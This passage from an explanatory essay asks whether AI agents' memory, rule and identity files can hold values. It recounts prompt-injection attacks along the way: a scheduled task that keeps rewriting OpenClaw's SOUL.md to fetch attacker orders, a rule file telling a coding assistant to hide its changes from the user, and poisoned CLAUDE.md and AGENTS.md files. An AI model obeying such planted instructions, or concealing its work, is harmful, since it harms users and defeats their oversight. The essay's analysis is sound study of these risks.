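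The attacker uses the new channel to have OpenClaw create a scheduled task, a job that Windows runs automatically at set times. Every two minutes, the task rewrites SOUL.md to include an instruction to fetch further orders from the attacker's server. Closing the chat channel doesn't end the attack, because the harness still loads the altered file. If the user repaired SOUL.md by hand, the task would alter it again within two minutes.

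The document changed SOUL.md only indirectly. Before the file changed, the attacker could already use OpenClaw to copy and delete the employee's files, and Zenity went on to install conventional remote-control software through it. With the altered identity file, the attacker could keep steering the agent after the employee had closed the original channel. Because Windows ran the scheduled task, cleaning up all of OpenClaw's own files would have left the task in place.

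Every step of Zenity's attack used a feature that OpenClaw offers, so it needed no software bug. The evidence is again a filmed demonstration without a success rate, but later experiments, covered below, have measured how poisoned files affect OpenClaw's behaviour.

### How the planted content differs from chatbot memories

Most of what attackers planted in rule files were standing commands, like those Rehberger and Radware planted in ChatGPT. Such commands are harder to spot in a rule file because the legitimate entries are also instructions. An order to include a certain script on every page looks much like the rules around it, and somebody checking the file would have to know the project well to object, whereas an order to copy every conversation to a server looks out of place in a list of facts about a user's tastes.

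Pillar's attack also ordered the assistant to keep silent, which none of the earlier examples did. Rehberger hid the transmission from the user by making his image invisible, whereas Pillar made the assistant itself leave something out of its account of its work. Programmers depend on that account to decide what to check, and once an attacker can edit it, asking the assistant what it did no longer reveals the attack. Obeying this order is also harder to explain as a simple mistake about the project than obeying the command about the script, because programmers generally want to know what an assistant has changed. Still, an assistant that believed the false claim about company policy might have thought the silence was authorised.

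A file can also state who the agent is, and that statement would probably be in SOUL.md. For instance, an attacker who reversed that file's boundary about private information would come closer to changing a value than one who added a coding rule.

Zenity left the agent's stated identity unchanged and modified SOUL.md by adding a standing command to fetch orders. The command would have had a similar effect in a rule file or a chatbot's memory. Putting it in the identity file mainly gave it a wider reach, because OpenClaw loads SOUL.md whatever it is working on. As with ZombieAgent's emails, the attacker could also change the orders later without touching the stored text. Whether an attack on an identity file changes the agent's stated identity therefore depends on what the attacker writes there.

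### Attempts on real projects

Pillar, Liu and colleagues, and Zenity all attacked systems they had set up themselves, and none described a real victim. Many real attacks on coding tools use files that look like rule files but work differently. A coding assistant's folder often also contains settings that make the computer run a command as soon as someone opens the project. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* describes Miasma, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) that planted such settings for seven tools, including Claude Code and Cursor. The software runs the attacker's command directly, and the model doesn't have to read an instruction or decide to follow it, so these attacks are not evidence about the agent's values.

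TrapDoor was a campaign of malicious software packages, in 384 versions, that stole passwords and cryptocurrency wallets. According to the technology site Notebookcheck, it also planted rule files for Cursor and Claude Code in other people's projects. The packages could steal data by themselves, so a theft would not show that an assistant had obeyed a planted file.

The best evidence of how an agent responded comes from February 2026. *hackerbot-claw* (Sharma, 2026), an analysis by the company StepSecurity, covers a GitHub account that described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The account attacked at least seven public projects and ran its own code in several of them by conventional means. One target, ambient-code/platform, used Claude Code to review pull requests automatically. The attacker submitted a pull request that replaced the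 project's CLAUDE.md, including 109 lines of genuine documentation, with instructions to deface the project's front page and post a false approval. The review system loaded this version as if it were the project's own rule file.

Claude Code, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, refused and posted a warning to the maintainers. The attacker then tried a subtler version written to resemble the project's review policy, and Claude Code refused that too. If the maintainers had accepted either request, the harness would have loaded the malicious file in every later session on the project.

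These refusals are encouraging, but there were only two attempts, and they don't show that the problem in AIShellJack's results has gone away. Claude was also asked to review the proposed changes, including the new CLAUDE.md, so it could see that the instructions came from the person whose work it was reviewing. An assistant that loads a rule file accepted months ago has no such clue. Claude's limited tools would have kept it from changing the project's files even if it had tried, but it could post comments, so only its refusal prevented the false approval.

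In October 2026, the security company Forever Security described an attack on a customer's computer. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, reports that a file had appeared in the Downloads folder with instructions meant to make Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, install a malicious package. The fuller Chinese version, *AI 程式開發工具的擴充套件後門與惡意指引檔* (2026), adds that the file was an AGENTS.md disguised as ordinary engineering standards. Forever's software stopped the attack before Codex installed the package.

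When the researchers found the file, they did not know how it had got there, but they pointed out that a website can place a file in the Downloads folder without a click. Codex follows an AGENTS.md only in a folder that the user trusts, and Downloads counts as trusted once the user has worked there. Such an attack would not require the victim to copy a rule file or download someone else's project. The planted text also included instructions to change Codex's settings for the whole machine, so a single file in Downloads could have affected the agent's work in every other folder.

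## Do memory entries and rule files pass the tests for belonging to an agent's mind?

Attackers have planted instructions in memory entries, rule files and identity files, and agents have acted on many of them. Whether such attacks can affect an agent's values depends first on whether these files can be part of its mind. Clark and Chalmers's conditions (constant availability, easy access, automatic endorsement and past endorsement) all describe how the notebook relates to Otto, so applying them to AI requires deciding who or what takes Otto's place.

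### The model, the agent or the user

Philosophers disagree about what would have the mind if a language model had one. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews the options. The most obvious is the model, because it reads the files. Strictly speaking, a model is a mathematical function fixed by its weights. The same function handles many conversations at once, and none of them changes it. David Chalmers rejects the model partly for that reason and partly because its behaviour varies so widely between contexts. The hardware is also a poor candidate, since one conversation can move between data centres and one chip can serve several conversations. Other candidates are the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in a single conversation, and the thread, which is a series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation from one another. Chalmers favours threads.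 Beckmann and Butlin favour virtual instances, or views that pick out the individual partly by its persona.

A virtual instance lasts only as long as its conversation, but stored files matter because they last longer. If every session involves a new individual, a memory file is like a notebook that a stranger left for Otto. He might follow it, but it could hardly hold his long-standing beliefs. On the persona views, an identity file helps set the persona, so it might help determine which mind is present instead of being part of one.

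The philosopher Jonathan Birch doubts that a continuing individual exists even within one conversation. He argues that only the transcript and the unchanged weights connect one step of a model's processing to the next, and that this is too little. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the model also carries forward internal information that it computed from the earlier text. Even in Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 separate channels of such information. This answers Birch for a single conversation. But at the start of a new session, the model normally has only its weights and whatever text the harness supplies, which are the only connections Birch recognized.

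The agent lasts from one session to the next and can have abilities that the model lacks. Van Duijn and colleagues give the example of Hanabi, a cooperative card game, in which adding explicit steps for reasoning and checking turned failed coordination into reasonable play. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction for memory, reserving the term "LLM memory" for mechanisms that alter the model's internal state and treating a lasting external store as the agent's memory.

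*ChatGPT, extended* (Smart, Clowes and Clark, 2025) puts an AI model in Otto's place and reaches a different verdict. The paper describes "Digital Andy", which combined a GPT-3.5 model with a searchable database of 58 publications by Andy Clark, Chalmers's co-author. When a user asked a question, an app found the most relevant passages and put them in the model's prompt. The paper concludes that the database was not part of an extended system centred on the model, because the model never decided to look anything up. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to go to the museum, but the model received whatever the app sent. The paper calls this the agency problem. It doesn't arise in newer systems where the model chooses when to search. A footnote adds that the three authors, including Clark, disagree about how much the problem matters.

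If the mind belongs to the agent, the software that fetches the text is part of the agent, and the problem largely disappears. Smart and colleagues come close to this point when they ask why the app should count as part of the model's extended system rather than the other way around.

The remaining candidate for the mind that the entries belong to is the user, who is also the closest fit to the original thesis. *Extended Cognition and the Internet* quotes Clark's view that cognition stays centred on a biological organism even when it extends beyond that organism, but then challenges this by putting a machine at the centre. In an interview that Downes quotes on his website, Clark says he expects people to routinely extend their minds with personalised AI. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* applies the thesis to a person's desires as well as their beliefs and memories. So if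 a user relies on her assistant's notes as Otto relies on his notebook, the notes could be part of her mind.

Many actual notes would not qualify. ChatGPT saved nearly all the entries in the study of users' archives without being asked, so most of them record nothing that the user had consciously endorsed. Oliveira (2025) argues in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* that the human must apply Clark's conditions and be able to keep applying them as the technology changes. A user who never opens the memory settings isn't applying them.

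A file might belong to an agent's mind, a user's mind, both or neither. The agent is the best candidate for the owner of stored values. Values are standing dispositions, so whatever has them must last longer than a conversation. The weights also last that long, but many agents with quite different files share the same weights.

### The four conditions applied

With the agent in Otto's place, the files do well on different conditions:

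| | Memory entry retrieved when relevant | Rule file loaded for one project | Identity file loaded every session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant availability | Weak | Strong, but only in the project | Strong |
| Easy access | Depends on the search | Strong | Strong |
| Automatic endorsement | Usual | Usual | Usual |
| Past endorsement | Often met | Rarely met | Varies |

Constant availability requires an agent both to have the record at hand and to consult it. An agent can do one without the other, as Khan and Lipizzi (2026) found in *Memory in the Loop* when they gave agents a very fast memory store but a short context window. In a six-turn task about a trip, agents without the store recalled none of the five facts they needed, while agents with it recalled between 3.6 and 4.8 on average, depending on the model. Every fact the agents with the store missed was in it, but they searched it only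 once per run, and the search returned just eight items, though they had saved up to 17.

Khan and Lipizzi therefore don't claim that this store was part of the agents' working memory. They do make that claim for a different design, in which the software checks the store before every action. A memory entry that stays on disk until the agent looks for it resembles the store in the trip task. An identity file is closer to the other design, because the harness supplies it whether or not the model requests it. Here too, it matters whether the mind in question is the model's or the agent's. Smart and colleagues wanted the model to decide when to look things up, but if the mind is the agent's, its tie to a file is strongest when the harness supplies the file automatically.

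Some agents' files come closer to constant availability than Otto's notebook does. *Measuring What Persists* (2026) describes Ada, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. Ada's software supplies an identity document at the start of every session, which sets out eleven values and how each can go wrong. The software also adds a fixed statement of identity every time it calls the model.

A rule file is constantly available only within its project. Otto would be in a similar position if he left his notebook at the office whenever he went home. Its entries might still record how he does things at the office, but they would be poor candidates for values, which have to guide choices across many tasks. This is a matter of degree, since a large project can involve many kinds of task. Some memory entries, such as the pnpm preference, are limited in the same way as rule files.

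Once text is in the context window, the model can draw on it at every step, so loaded files meet the condition of easy access. Text that the harness hasn't loaded is harder to access because it must first be found. Digital Andy answered a question about Clark's cat, Lolo, when the app searched Clark's publications by paragraph. When the app searched by longer sections, it didn't find the passage, and the model gave no indication that Clark had a cat.

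Retrieval speed also matters. Khan and Lipizzi gave agents a fixed amount of time to use memory in each turn and varied only how fast the store answered. With the fastest store, the agents did not needlessly repeat any of their 12 actions. When each lookup took 110 milliseconds, they had no time for any lookups and repeated 7.2 actions on average. Otto needs seconds to find a page, so by this measure his notebook is long-term memory rather than working memory. A file can still store values, since values are also long-standing states.

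Agents mostly act on what their files contain, though Claude Code refused a poisoned rule file. This probably doesn't disqualify the files, because automatic endorsement only requires acceptance to be the normal response. Otto would presumably hesitate over an absurd entry in his notebook, and Inga might doubt a memory that made no sense.

Past endorsement reverses the ranking, with memory entries meeting this condition best because an earlier session of the same agent usually wrote them. People write most rule files, so the agent has rules it never considered. Identity files vary because only some agents may edit their own. Requiring all four conditions therefore excludes most rule files and many identity files. Clark and Chalmers were unsure whether to require past endorsement, and without it, the identity file is the best candidate for being part of the agent's mind.

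### The case for parity

Suppose two agents run on the same model, but only one has a line in its identity file about keeping private information private. If that agent withholds such information in mail, chat and shared documents while the other passes it on, an observer can predict what both will do by assuming that the first has a priority the other lacks. The weights cannot explain the difference because they are identical. The example parallels the Twin Otto case, with a value in place of an address.

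*Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) goes further. In its formal model, an agent's identity at any moment consists of whatever is in the text the language model is processing, so an agent meant to protect privacy has that trait only while words about privacy are in its context. That seems too strong, since training can make a model protect privacy without a reminder. But it fairly describes what a line about privacy contributes when training hasn't settled whether the model will protect it.

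Mainen makes a similar argument about an agent's memory in *The Library Theorem* (2026). He holds that a model with an indexed file system is a different cognitive system, not simply a model with a tool, because the files serve the same function as a larger context window. He adds that the system has to consult its files, since a model that ignores them because it already "knows" the answer is relying on its weights alone.

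Some posts written in the voice of AI agents apply the thesis to the agents themselves. Damon's *Files as Organs* describes four files that hold the narrator's plan, memory, skills and values, and claims that they meet all four conditions. The files load at every start, the narrator can read them instantly, and it wrote them in earlier sessions. The narrator also endorses the plan in the file without asking whether it is really its own, because "it *is* my plan by definition". The post also offers what it calls an existence proof. When the narrator tried to do without its files, it lost continuity and began to make things up. The post concludes that the files are where the narrator is, not merely where it stores things.

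A post like this can show how someone has set up an agent, and the conditions could plausibly hold in the design it describes. It cannot show that an AI wrote it without human help, that the events happened as described, or that the narrator has a mind. It is also weak as an existence proof because it reports no measurements. Even if the agent does badly without its files, that shows only that it depends on them, as a programmer might depend on a manual.

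The eloquence of such posts is not evidence either, because a model given Clark's arguments in its prompt or training can produce his conclusions whether or not they are true of it. Digital Andy, which was GPT-3.5 with passages from Clark in its prompt, discussed language models in mental terms and defended the idea that they could have extended minds. *The Situated Identity Test* (2026) argues more generally that a coherent persona does not show that an agent's behaviour comes from its own recorded history. The agent may be improvising from a short description of a character.

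### Deception in shared space

In *Externalism, Epistemic Artefacts and The Extended Mind* (2004), Kim Sterelny objected to treating notebooks as parts of minds. His objection bears directly on planted entries because it starts from the fact that other people can get at a notebook. Parsell reconstructs the argument in *The cognitive cost of extending an evolutionary mind into the environment* (2005). Predators hide and mimic, so their prey need ways of detecting deception. Animals that live in groups also face deception from their companions. For example, a young baboon may scream as if under attack so that its mother chases off another baboon that has just dug up a tuber.

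Humans depend on one another more than other animals do, so they have evolved ways to check what others tell them, and they need to use them on any record that others can alter. But the more Otto checks his notebook, the less automatically he endorses its entries, and the less the notebook resembles memory. He seems to have to choose between a notebook that is reliable and one that is part of his mind.

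Parsell accepts that people need such guards but argues that guarding can take little effort. His first reason is that the brain may be a network that spreads each thing it learns over many connections. In such a network, everything learned, including any wariness about cheats, affects every task, so the wariness takes no extra attention. Language models are networks of roughly this kind, and Claude Code's refusals suggest that training can produce such wariness. AIShellJack's results show that a guard that takes little effort may also work poorly.

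Parsell also argues that people can rely on features of the environment to protect stored information. Otto would notice an entry that wasn't in his handwriting, and a phone's owner can set a password and keep a backup in case of theft. These safeguards work less well for agents, because all text in a memory file looks alike, whoever prompted it. In several of the attacks on chatbots, neither handwriting nor a password would have helped, because the chatbot wrote the entry itself, as though a stranger had talked Otto into writing something in his notebook.

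Sterelny also complained that Clark underplayed tools that many people share. Parsell admits that Sterelny's case is strongest where minds would have to extend into other people, and he replies more tentatively there. He argues that checking up on a partner can damage the relationship, and that in a good one the risk of deception may be lower than the risk of misremembering. That kind of trust might exist in a small team that shares a rule file, but not between a programmer and the strangers whose rule file they download from a public collection.

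Clark later described a related dilemma about knowledge. The better an outside resource works as part of someone's mental machinery, the less they can examine it with skill and care. His solution is that much of the checking happens below the level of the person. The brain constantly predicts what it will encounter, and this can help it weigh information without the person stopping to inspect the source. Trusting a resource without inspecting it could then be reasonable, as long as the background checking works.

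The nearest equivalent in an AI agent is the model's trained tendency to ignore text that doesn't fit the situation. But AIShellJack got past Cursor by making its commands seem part of the task. Sterelny's objection therefore doesn't show that an agent's files fall outside its mind. Current agents meet the automatic-endorsement condition rather easily, partly because their guards are weak.

### Dependence without membership

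Two other objections would apply even if nobody ever tampered with a file. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa argue that supporters of the extended mind confuse causal coupling with constitution. On Khan and Lipizzi's account of the objection, no measurement of speed, reliability or closeness can show that a resource is part of a cognitive process rather than just an input to it. Khan and Lipizzi concede that their own measurements can't show this. They claim that a fast enough store does the same job as the context window, which researchers already call the agent's working memory. Someone who rejects that use of "working memory" can still accept all of their results.

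*The Write Kind of Memory* (Popple, 2026) summarises a test that Adams and Aizawa also propose for what is truly cognitive. They say cognition involves particular kinds of neural processing, and representations that don't get their meaning from someone else's interpretation. The words in a notebook fail because they mean something only to people who can read them, and the words in SOUL.md would fail for the same reason. But the model might well fail too, since it isn't a brain and it learned its language from text that people wrote. The test would then be a reason to deny that an AI agent has a mind at all, rather than a reason to count the weights as part of its mind and exclude the files.

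Smart and colleagues suggest avoiding this dispute by replacing the word "cognitive" with "computational". Researchers have applied the same kind of reasoning to things that nobody considers mental, such as how bluefin tuna swim. Values can also be described in computational terms if they are defined by what they do. One can then ask whether an agent's disposition to protect privacy depends partly on a file without first settling whether the agent thinks.

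Rupert (2004), in *Challenges to the Hypothesis of Extended Cognition*, makes an objection that is harder to avoid. He contrasts extended cognition with embedded cognition, the view that the mind is inside the head but relies heavily on things outside it. Suppose a man wants to speak to his best friend, who is the only other person in the room. He can just look for whatever is moving, instead of comparing everything he sees with a detailed mental picture of the friend. The room makes his task easier without becoming part of his mind.

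Rupert argues that if the embedded view explains everything the extended view explains, we should prefer it, because it requires less change to established ideas. He also rejects the inference that something must be part of cognition if we can't understand cognition without it. Nobody can fully understand Germany's invasion of Poland without knowing about the German economy of the 1920s, but that economy was not part of the invasion.

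In a simple embedded account of agents, the model has a trained disposition to follow instructions in its context, the harness supplies an instruction, and the model follows it. Zhou and colleagues describe stored files in a compatible way when they remark that a shopping list doesn't expand a person's memory but takes over some of its work. The embedded account is probably the better one for an engineer who wants to know why an agent ran a particular command, since it separates the instruction, which someone can edit, from the model, which they would have to retrain.

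Rupert's appeal to established ideas has less force for AI than for humans. Psychology has long treated the human organism as the thing that has a mind, so there is an existing view to conserve. There is no such agreement about language models, as the dispute over instances and threads shows. Philosophers who look for a stable set of beliefs and desires have mostly given up on finding it in the model alone. The agent with its files is a more useful unit than the model for predicting what an agent will tend to favour over the coming months, but Rupert could fairly reply that usefulness doesn't settle what is part of a mind.

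Popple accepts that a mental state is whatever plays the right role, but denies that a notebook plays the role of memory. Human memory reconstructs the past each time, blends in new information, and presents the result with more or less confidence. Otto's notebook presents an old lunch and the museum's address with equal confidence. Files in current agents are less static than the notebook, since some agents rework their own memories, but a line of text still doesn't carry a degree of confidence unless somebody writes one in. Similarly, OpenClaw's rule about private things doesn't specify how much privacy matters when it conflicts with, say, a user's urgent request. The model has to weigh the two, so the file contains at most part of the value.

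### What an agent keeps without its files

If Otto loses his notebook, he is still Otto. He keeps his character, his habits and most of what he learned before his illness, and his wish to see the exhibition was never in the notebook. An AI agent that loses its files also keeps everything the model learned in training, including language, general knowledge and, in many cases, values, even though the files seem to be all that makes it a particular individual. Anthropic, for example, trains Claude using a written constitution that describes a character and what it cares about.

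Otto's case is closer to an agent's than it first appears, because both Otto and a model whose weights don't change have an old store of knowledge that they can no longer reliably add to. The important difference is that Otto's notebook contains things he could not otherwise remember, while an agent's file may repeat what the model has already learned.

Smart and colleagues ran into this problem when they asked Digital Andy's model 20 questions with and without the database. Without the database, and with only a standard helpful-assistant prompt, the model didn't recognise Clark's term "wideware" and took a question about Otto to be about the German name. When they asked it to impersonate Clark, still without the database, it got both right, so the information was already in the weights. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem, and they answer it by imagining that Inga uses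 a notebook too. If she relies on the notebook, it plays the same part for her as for Otto, even though she could have remembered the address. But the notebook isn't part of her belief if she looks at the page and then goes by memory anyway. They found some signs that the model did use the passages it received. On one question, it made a connection to Clark's later work that it had missed without the passages. Their comparison was informal, however, and used only one answer per question.

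Inga's notebook suggests testing a stored value by removing its line from the file and seeing whether the agent's choices change. If an agent protects private information just as firmly without OpenClaw's rule, the value was in the weights and the rule only restated it. Several of Ada's eleven values may be of this kind, since many developers train their models to be honest and helpful. A preference for pnpm is different, because the model didn't learn this programmer's preferences in training. The further a line departs from what the model would have done anyway, the more the resulting disposition depends on the file. Most planted entries depart far from it, since an attacker has no reason to plant an instruction the agent would already follow.

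## Does a planted entry change the agent's values or deceive it?

If an identity file is part of an agent's mind, an attacker who adds a line to it might change the agent's behavior by giving it a false belief, without changing its values. Similarly, if somebody wrote a wrong address in Otto's notebook, he would walk to the wrong street but still want to see the exhibition. Whether a planted entry can also change the agent's values depends partly on whether a file can hold a preference.

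### Can a file hold a preference?

In his 2008 foreword to Clark's book *Supersizing the Mind*, Chalmers went beyond the story of Otto and wrote that his new iPhone "harbors my desires", because he called up a memo of his favourite dishes when he ordered at a local restaurant. Colombetti and Roberts (2014), in *Extending the extended mind*, quote another passage from the foreword, in which Chalmers thinks there is "something to be said" for extended desires and perhaps even extended moods.

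The memo is an ambiguous example because it might hold Chalmers's preference for certain dishes, or it might hold only the information that he likes them, while the liking stays in his head. If a prankster added tripe to the memo, Chalmers might order tripe and then find that he hated it. In that case, the prankster would have given him a false belief about his tastes, since a changed preference would have lasted after he tasted the tripe.

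Sterelny doubted that Otto could keep his preferences in a notebook, arguing that it might remind Otto of what he wants but could not replace the wanting, which involves feelings and the body. Colombetti and Roberts reply that parity requires the person and the notebook together, not the notebook alone, to do what we would recognise as having the desire. The same applies to an agent, since a line in SOUL.md can't rank options until a model uses it to choose.

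Sterelny's point about feelings applies differently to an AI agent, which may have no feelings at all. If preferences require feelings, an agent without feelings has no preferences in its files or its weights for an attacker to change. But if a value is only a standing disposition to choose, a lack of feelings doesn't prevent part of it from being kept in a file.

One of Colombetti and Roberts's examples is very close to an identity file. A man who wants to be more courteous buys a manual of good manners, carries it everywhere, trusts it, and follows its advice so smoothly that anyone would call him courteous if he behaved the same way without it. Without the manual, he has only a vague wish to behave better and struggles to keep to it. Colombetti and Roberts conclude that the manual is part of his courtesy. But the manual serves an aim the man had before he bought it, while an attacker's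 entry need not serve any aim the agent already had.

Colombetti and Roberts argue that not all such cases are about belief. In another of their examples, a woman called Eve writes down her parents' failings in a diary, and rereading it renews her resentment. One could say that the diary holds her beliefs about her parents and that the resentment they cause is in her head. Colombetti and Roberts answer by changing the examples so that the records contain pictures or commands. A command such as "keep it up!" is neither true nor false, so nobody can believe it.

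Many planted entries are also commands, so this reply seems to support the case for extended values. It doesn't settle the matter, since people often obey a command because of something they believe, such as that the speaker is their employer. A command in a file might work the same way.

Gertler would object to the question. She argues in *The Narrow Mind* that Otto's notebook affects what he does only through the thoughts he has when he reads it. Twin Otto's notebook gives the wrong street, 51st, but if he misread it as 53rd, he would walk to the right one. In *Overextending the mind?* (2007), she concludes that the mind consists only of occurrent states, the attitudes and experiences a person is having at the time. On that view, a line in SOUL.md would not be a value while it sits on disk.

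But on this view nothing else that lies dormant is strictly part of a mind either. A surgeon who secretly altered a sleeping man's deepest commitments would not yet have altered his mind, strictly speaking. Gertler treats Inga's memory and Otto's notebook alike, and by the same reasoning an agent's trained dispositions are no more part of its mind than its files are. Her argument is therefore a reason to doubt that standing values are part of any mind, not a special reason to describe planted entries as deception. *Two versions of the extended mind thesis* makes a related distinction between a claim about where a mind's physical basis lies and a claim about the nature of standing states, and the case for extended values needs the second claim.

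### The ownership dilemma

Even if a file can hold an agent's values, an entry written by an attacker might not be one of them. Clark and Chalmers's condition of past endorsement seems to address this problem. If an agent's values must be ones it has endorsed in the past, a planted entry is not the agent's own, and the attack leaves its values unchanged even though it behaves as if they had changed. If past endorsement isn't required, anyone who can write to the file can change the agent's values.

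In *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, Clowes, Smart and Heersmink describe what could happen to Otto if a notebook entry can count as his belief regardless of how it got there. While he sleeps, an intruder changes the museum's address in his notebook to 43rd Street. The intruder seems to have changed one of Otto's beliefs, and could presumably make him believe anything else in the same way. The paper adopts a distinction between acquisition manipulation, which gives someone a new belief, and eradication manipulation, which erases an old one. If files can hold values, an intruder could also give Otto an ambition or erase one.

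Clark and Chalmers were unsure from the start whether to require past endorsement, and according to Colombetti and Roberts, Clark later dropped the condition.

Past endorsement would also give less protection than one might expect. In several of the attacks on chatbots, the chatbot wrote the planted entry itself, so it had in some sense accepted the content before storing it. Gertler describes a more extreme case, in which a woman called Elsa dislikes some of her beliefs and hands control of her thoughts to a demon she mistakes for a virtuous creature. She never approves the particular beliefs he gives her, but Gertler argues that her approval of the arrangement is enough to meet even the fourth condition. An agent with a standing instruction to adopt every update to a public collection of rules would be in much the same position.

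Gertler thinks it absurd to count the demon as part of Elsa's mind. If Elsa wonders whether some alien force controls her thoughts, she is surely wondering about something outside herself. One can share that intuition about the demon and still think the beliefs he leaves behind are Elsa's. Similarly, what an attacker wrote might be part of an agent's mind even though the attacker is not.

Perhaps a planted entry starts out as foreign text and becomes the agent's own once it has guided the agent for long enough, the way people adopt habits. In another of Gertler's cases, someone replaces Otto's notebook for about an hour with a copy that gives a different address for the museum. Gertler says the copy is there too briefly for its contents to be Otto's beliefs.

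Applied to an agent, the idea oddly implies that the same line would deceive the agent on Monday and be one of its values by Friday, although the harness loaded it identically and the agent acted on it identically on both days. It is also unclear whether the entry or the notebook has to last. Gertler's prankster swaps the whole notebook, whereas the intruder in Clowes and colleagues' case changes one entry in a notebook that Otto has relied on for years. Clark and Chalmers described constancy as a feature of the notebook. If they were right, a new entry in an old notebook meets the requirement at once, and so does a new line in an identity file that the agent has used for months.

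### Frankfurt and Mele on manipulated people

Philosophers have long disputed the moral responsibility of people whose values someone else has changed. Harry Frankfurt held that responsibility depends on how a desire fits with the rest of the person's attitudes, not on where the desire came from.

Sider, in *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, such as smoke a cigarette, and a second-order desire as a desire to have a certain first-order desire. Someone has a second-order volition if they want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, as when a smoker wants to act on the desire to quit rather than the desire to smoke. Frankfurt used the term "wanton" for a being that doesn't care which of its desires moves it to act.

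Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt's view that when a person acts on a desire that he wholeheartedly supports and that fits well with his other attitudes, "it really does not matter how he got that way" as far as his responsibility is concerned. On this account, an agent could own a planted entry that fits with its other dispositions. A preference for one shop over another might fit, but an order to leak private messages would fit badly in an agent that otherwise protects privacy, and the agent might act on it without owning it.

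This kind of fit is easier to fake in a file than in a person. To give a man a new desire that he supports wholeheartedly, someone would need to change many connected attitudes. An attacker with access to SOUL.md could write the preference on one line and, on the next, that the agent cares deeply about it. One could discount such statements and look only for support in the model's training, but training may leave the model indifferent, as it presumably does about pnpm. An agent that follows whatever line it finds, without caring which, would be closer to Frankfurt's wanton than to a person with commitments.

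Mele argues that moral responsibility depends partly on how a person came to have their values. In his favourite kind of example, a woman has worked hard to become exceptionally kind. While she sleeps, manipulators replace her values with those of a ruthless killer, and in the morning she acts on them. Mele thinks she is not morally responsible for what she does that morning, even though her new values may fit together as well as any real killer's.

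His general principle removes responsibility when four things are true:

1. For years, the person's values ruled out even wanting to do this kind of thing.
2. The person was responsible for having those values.
3. Recent manipulation, to which the person did not consent, suddenly and radically transformed them.
4. Either the person now cannot bring themselves to act otherwise, or only values that the manipulators supplied could lead them to.

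The principle requires a responsible person to lack a certain kind of past, but it doesn't require them to have a past. Mele deliberately leaves room for beings who might begin life fully formed. He imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that receive a copy of someone's entire psychology and then live for no more than a minute, and he declines to say whether they would be responsible for their first decision. Some views treat each session of an AI agent as a new individual, which would have a lot in common with a minuteling.

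AI agents don't fit the principle neatly, because developers trained the model and the agent is hardly responsible for its earlier values in the way the kind woman was for hers. Mele discusses a similar human case: Mike, an unkind boy too young to be responsible for his character, whom manipulators make kind overnight. The principle doesn't cover Mike, but Mele is still reluctant to give him credit for a good deed the next morning, because his new values came from the manipulators and he would have had no chance of doing the deed without their intervention. The same reasoning could apply to an agent that acts on a planted entry.

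Mele, however, assumes in his examples that manipulation changes the agent's values, so they do not support the claim that a manipulated agent keeps its old ones. The kind woman's case is hard because she has a killer's values in the morning. If someone had merely convinced her that a loaded gun was a toy, she would have a false belief about the gun but the same values as before.

So the ownership dilemma treats two questions as one. An agent's history may decide whether it is responsible for a value, or whether the value is authentically its own, but the value's present role in the agent's choices can still decide whether the agent has it. If so, anyone who can write to the file may be able to set the agent's values. This is a weakness in the agent's design, but it is no more paradoxical than that a surgeon might alter a person's values.

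The manipulators in Mele's examples replace a whole system of values, whereas an attacker who plants an entry usually adds a few lines and leaves intact everything the model learned in training. The dispositions it learned there can still lead the model to resist the entry, which may be why Claude Code refused the poisoned rule file.

### Three readings of an attack

If an agent can have a planted value, the next question is which attacks plant one. Any attack can be read as value tampering, factual deception or authority deception, and each reading is convincing for some kinds of entry.

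The case that a planted entry changes an agent's values, rather than deceiving it, is strongest when the entry makes no claim about the world or anyone's wishes. Suppose an attacker rewrites OpenClaw's privacy boundary to rank openness above keeping private things private. The agent then shares messages it would have withheld before, even though it has the same information about each message and the people it concerns, so a false belief doesn't explain the change.

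One argument that a planted entry deceives the agent about facts is that the attack leaves the model's weights, and the aims it learned in training, unchanged. ChatGPT may still have aimed to give suitable advice after Radware altered a stored medical history. Apparent preferences often rest on factual claims too. An agent that recommends a company because planted marketing copy convinced it that the company's product is the best has no new loyalty to the company. This reading is compatible with the extended mind thesis, since the false history could be one of the agent's extended beliefs.

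Authority deception fits a common situation that the other two readings describe poorly. Suppose an office clerk pays an invoice because of a forged memo from the manager. The clerk may have every fact about the invoice right and is still loyal to the manager, but is wrong about what the manager asked for. An agent that aims to serve its user can make the same mistake, because the harness puts planted lines where the user's own instructions normally appear.

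Two findings from the attacks on rule files fit this reading. Pillar's attack relied partly on a false claim about company policy, and Liu and colleagues' commands almost never worked once they no longer looked like a required part of the job. We would expect both results if the assistants were trying to do what the project's owners wanted, but assistants that simply continued with whatever looked relevant might produce them too.

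Clark and Chalmers's objection to needless steps in explaining Otto's walk can also be raised against authority deception. Explaining every action of an agent by its belief that the user wrote the relevant line seems to add the same kind of step. If the agent responds to a line in the same way whoever wrote it, a belief about the author explains nothing, and the agent may have no such belief. But if the agent would act differently on learning that the user did not write the line, the belief helps explain its action.

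If planting an entry is authority deception, a forged preference gives the agent a false belief about what the user wants, and a genuine preference presumably gives it a true one. The line about pnpm would then record what the programmer wants, and the only value involved would be the agent's disposition to serve the programmer, so a long file of preferences could contain hardly any of the agent's values.

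### A worked example

A simple example shows how the three readings differ. A shopping agent scores each product by subtracting its price from its quality, both measured on the same point scale. Product A has a quality of 6 and a price of 3, so it scores 3. Product B has a quality of 8 and a price of 2, so it scores 6, and the agent buys B.

An attacker who wants to sell A could plant a false quality rating of 10. A's score rises to 10 − 3 = 7, and the agent buys A. Or the attacker could leave the ratings alone and plant a rule that gives A a 5-point bonus. A then scores 6 − 3 + 5 = 8, and the agent again buys A. The attacker could also attribute the same bonus to the user, for instance by recording that the user particularly wants products from A's maker.

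In all three cases the agent buys the same product, so the purchase doesn't reveal which kind of attack took place. What the agent does after learning more can reveal it:

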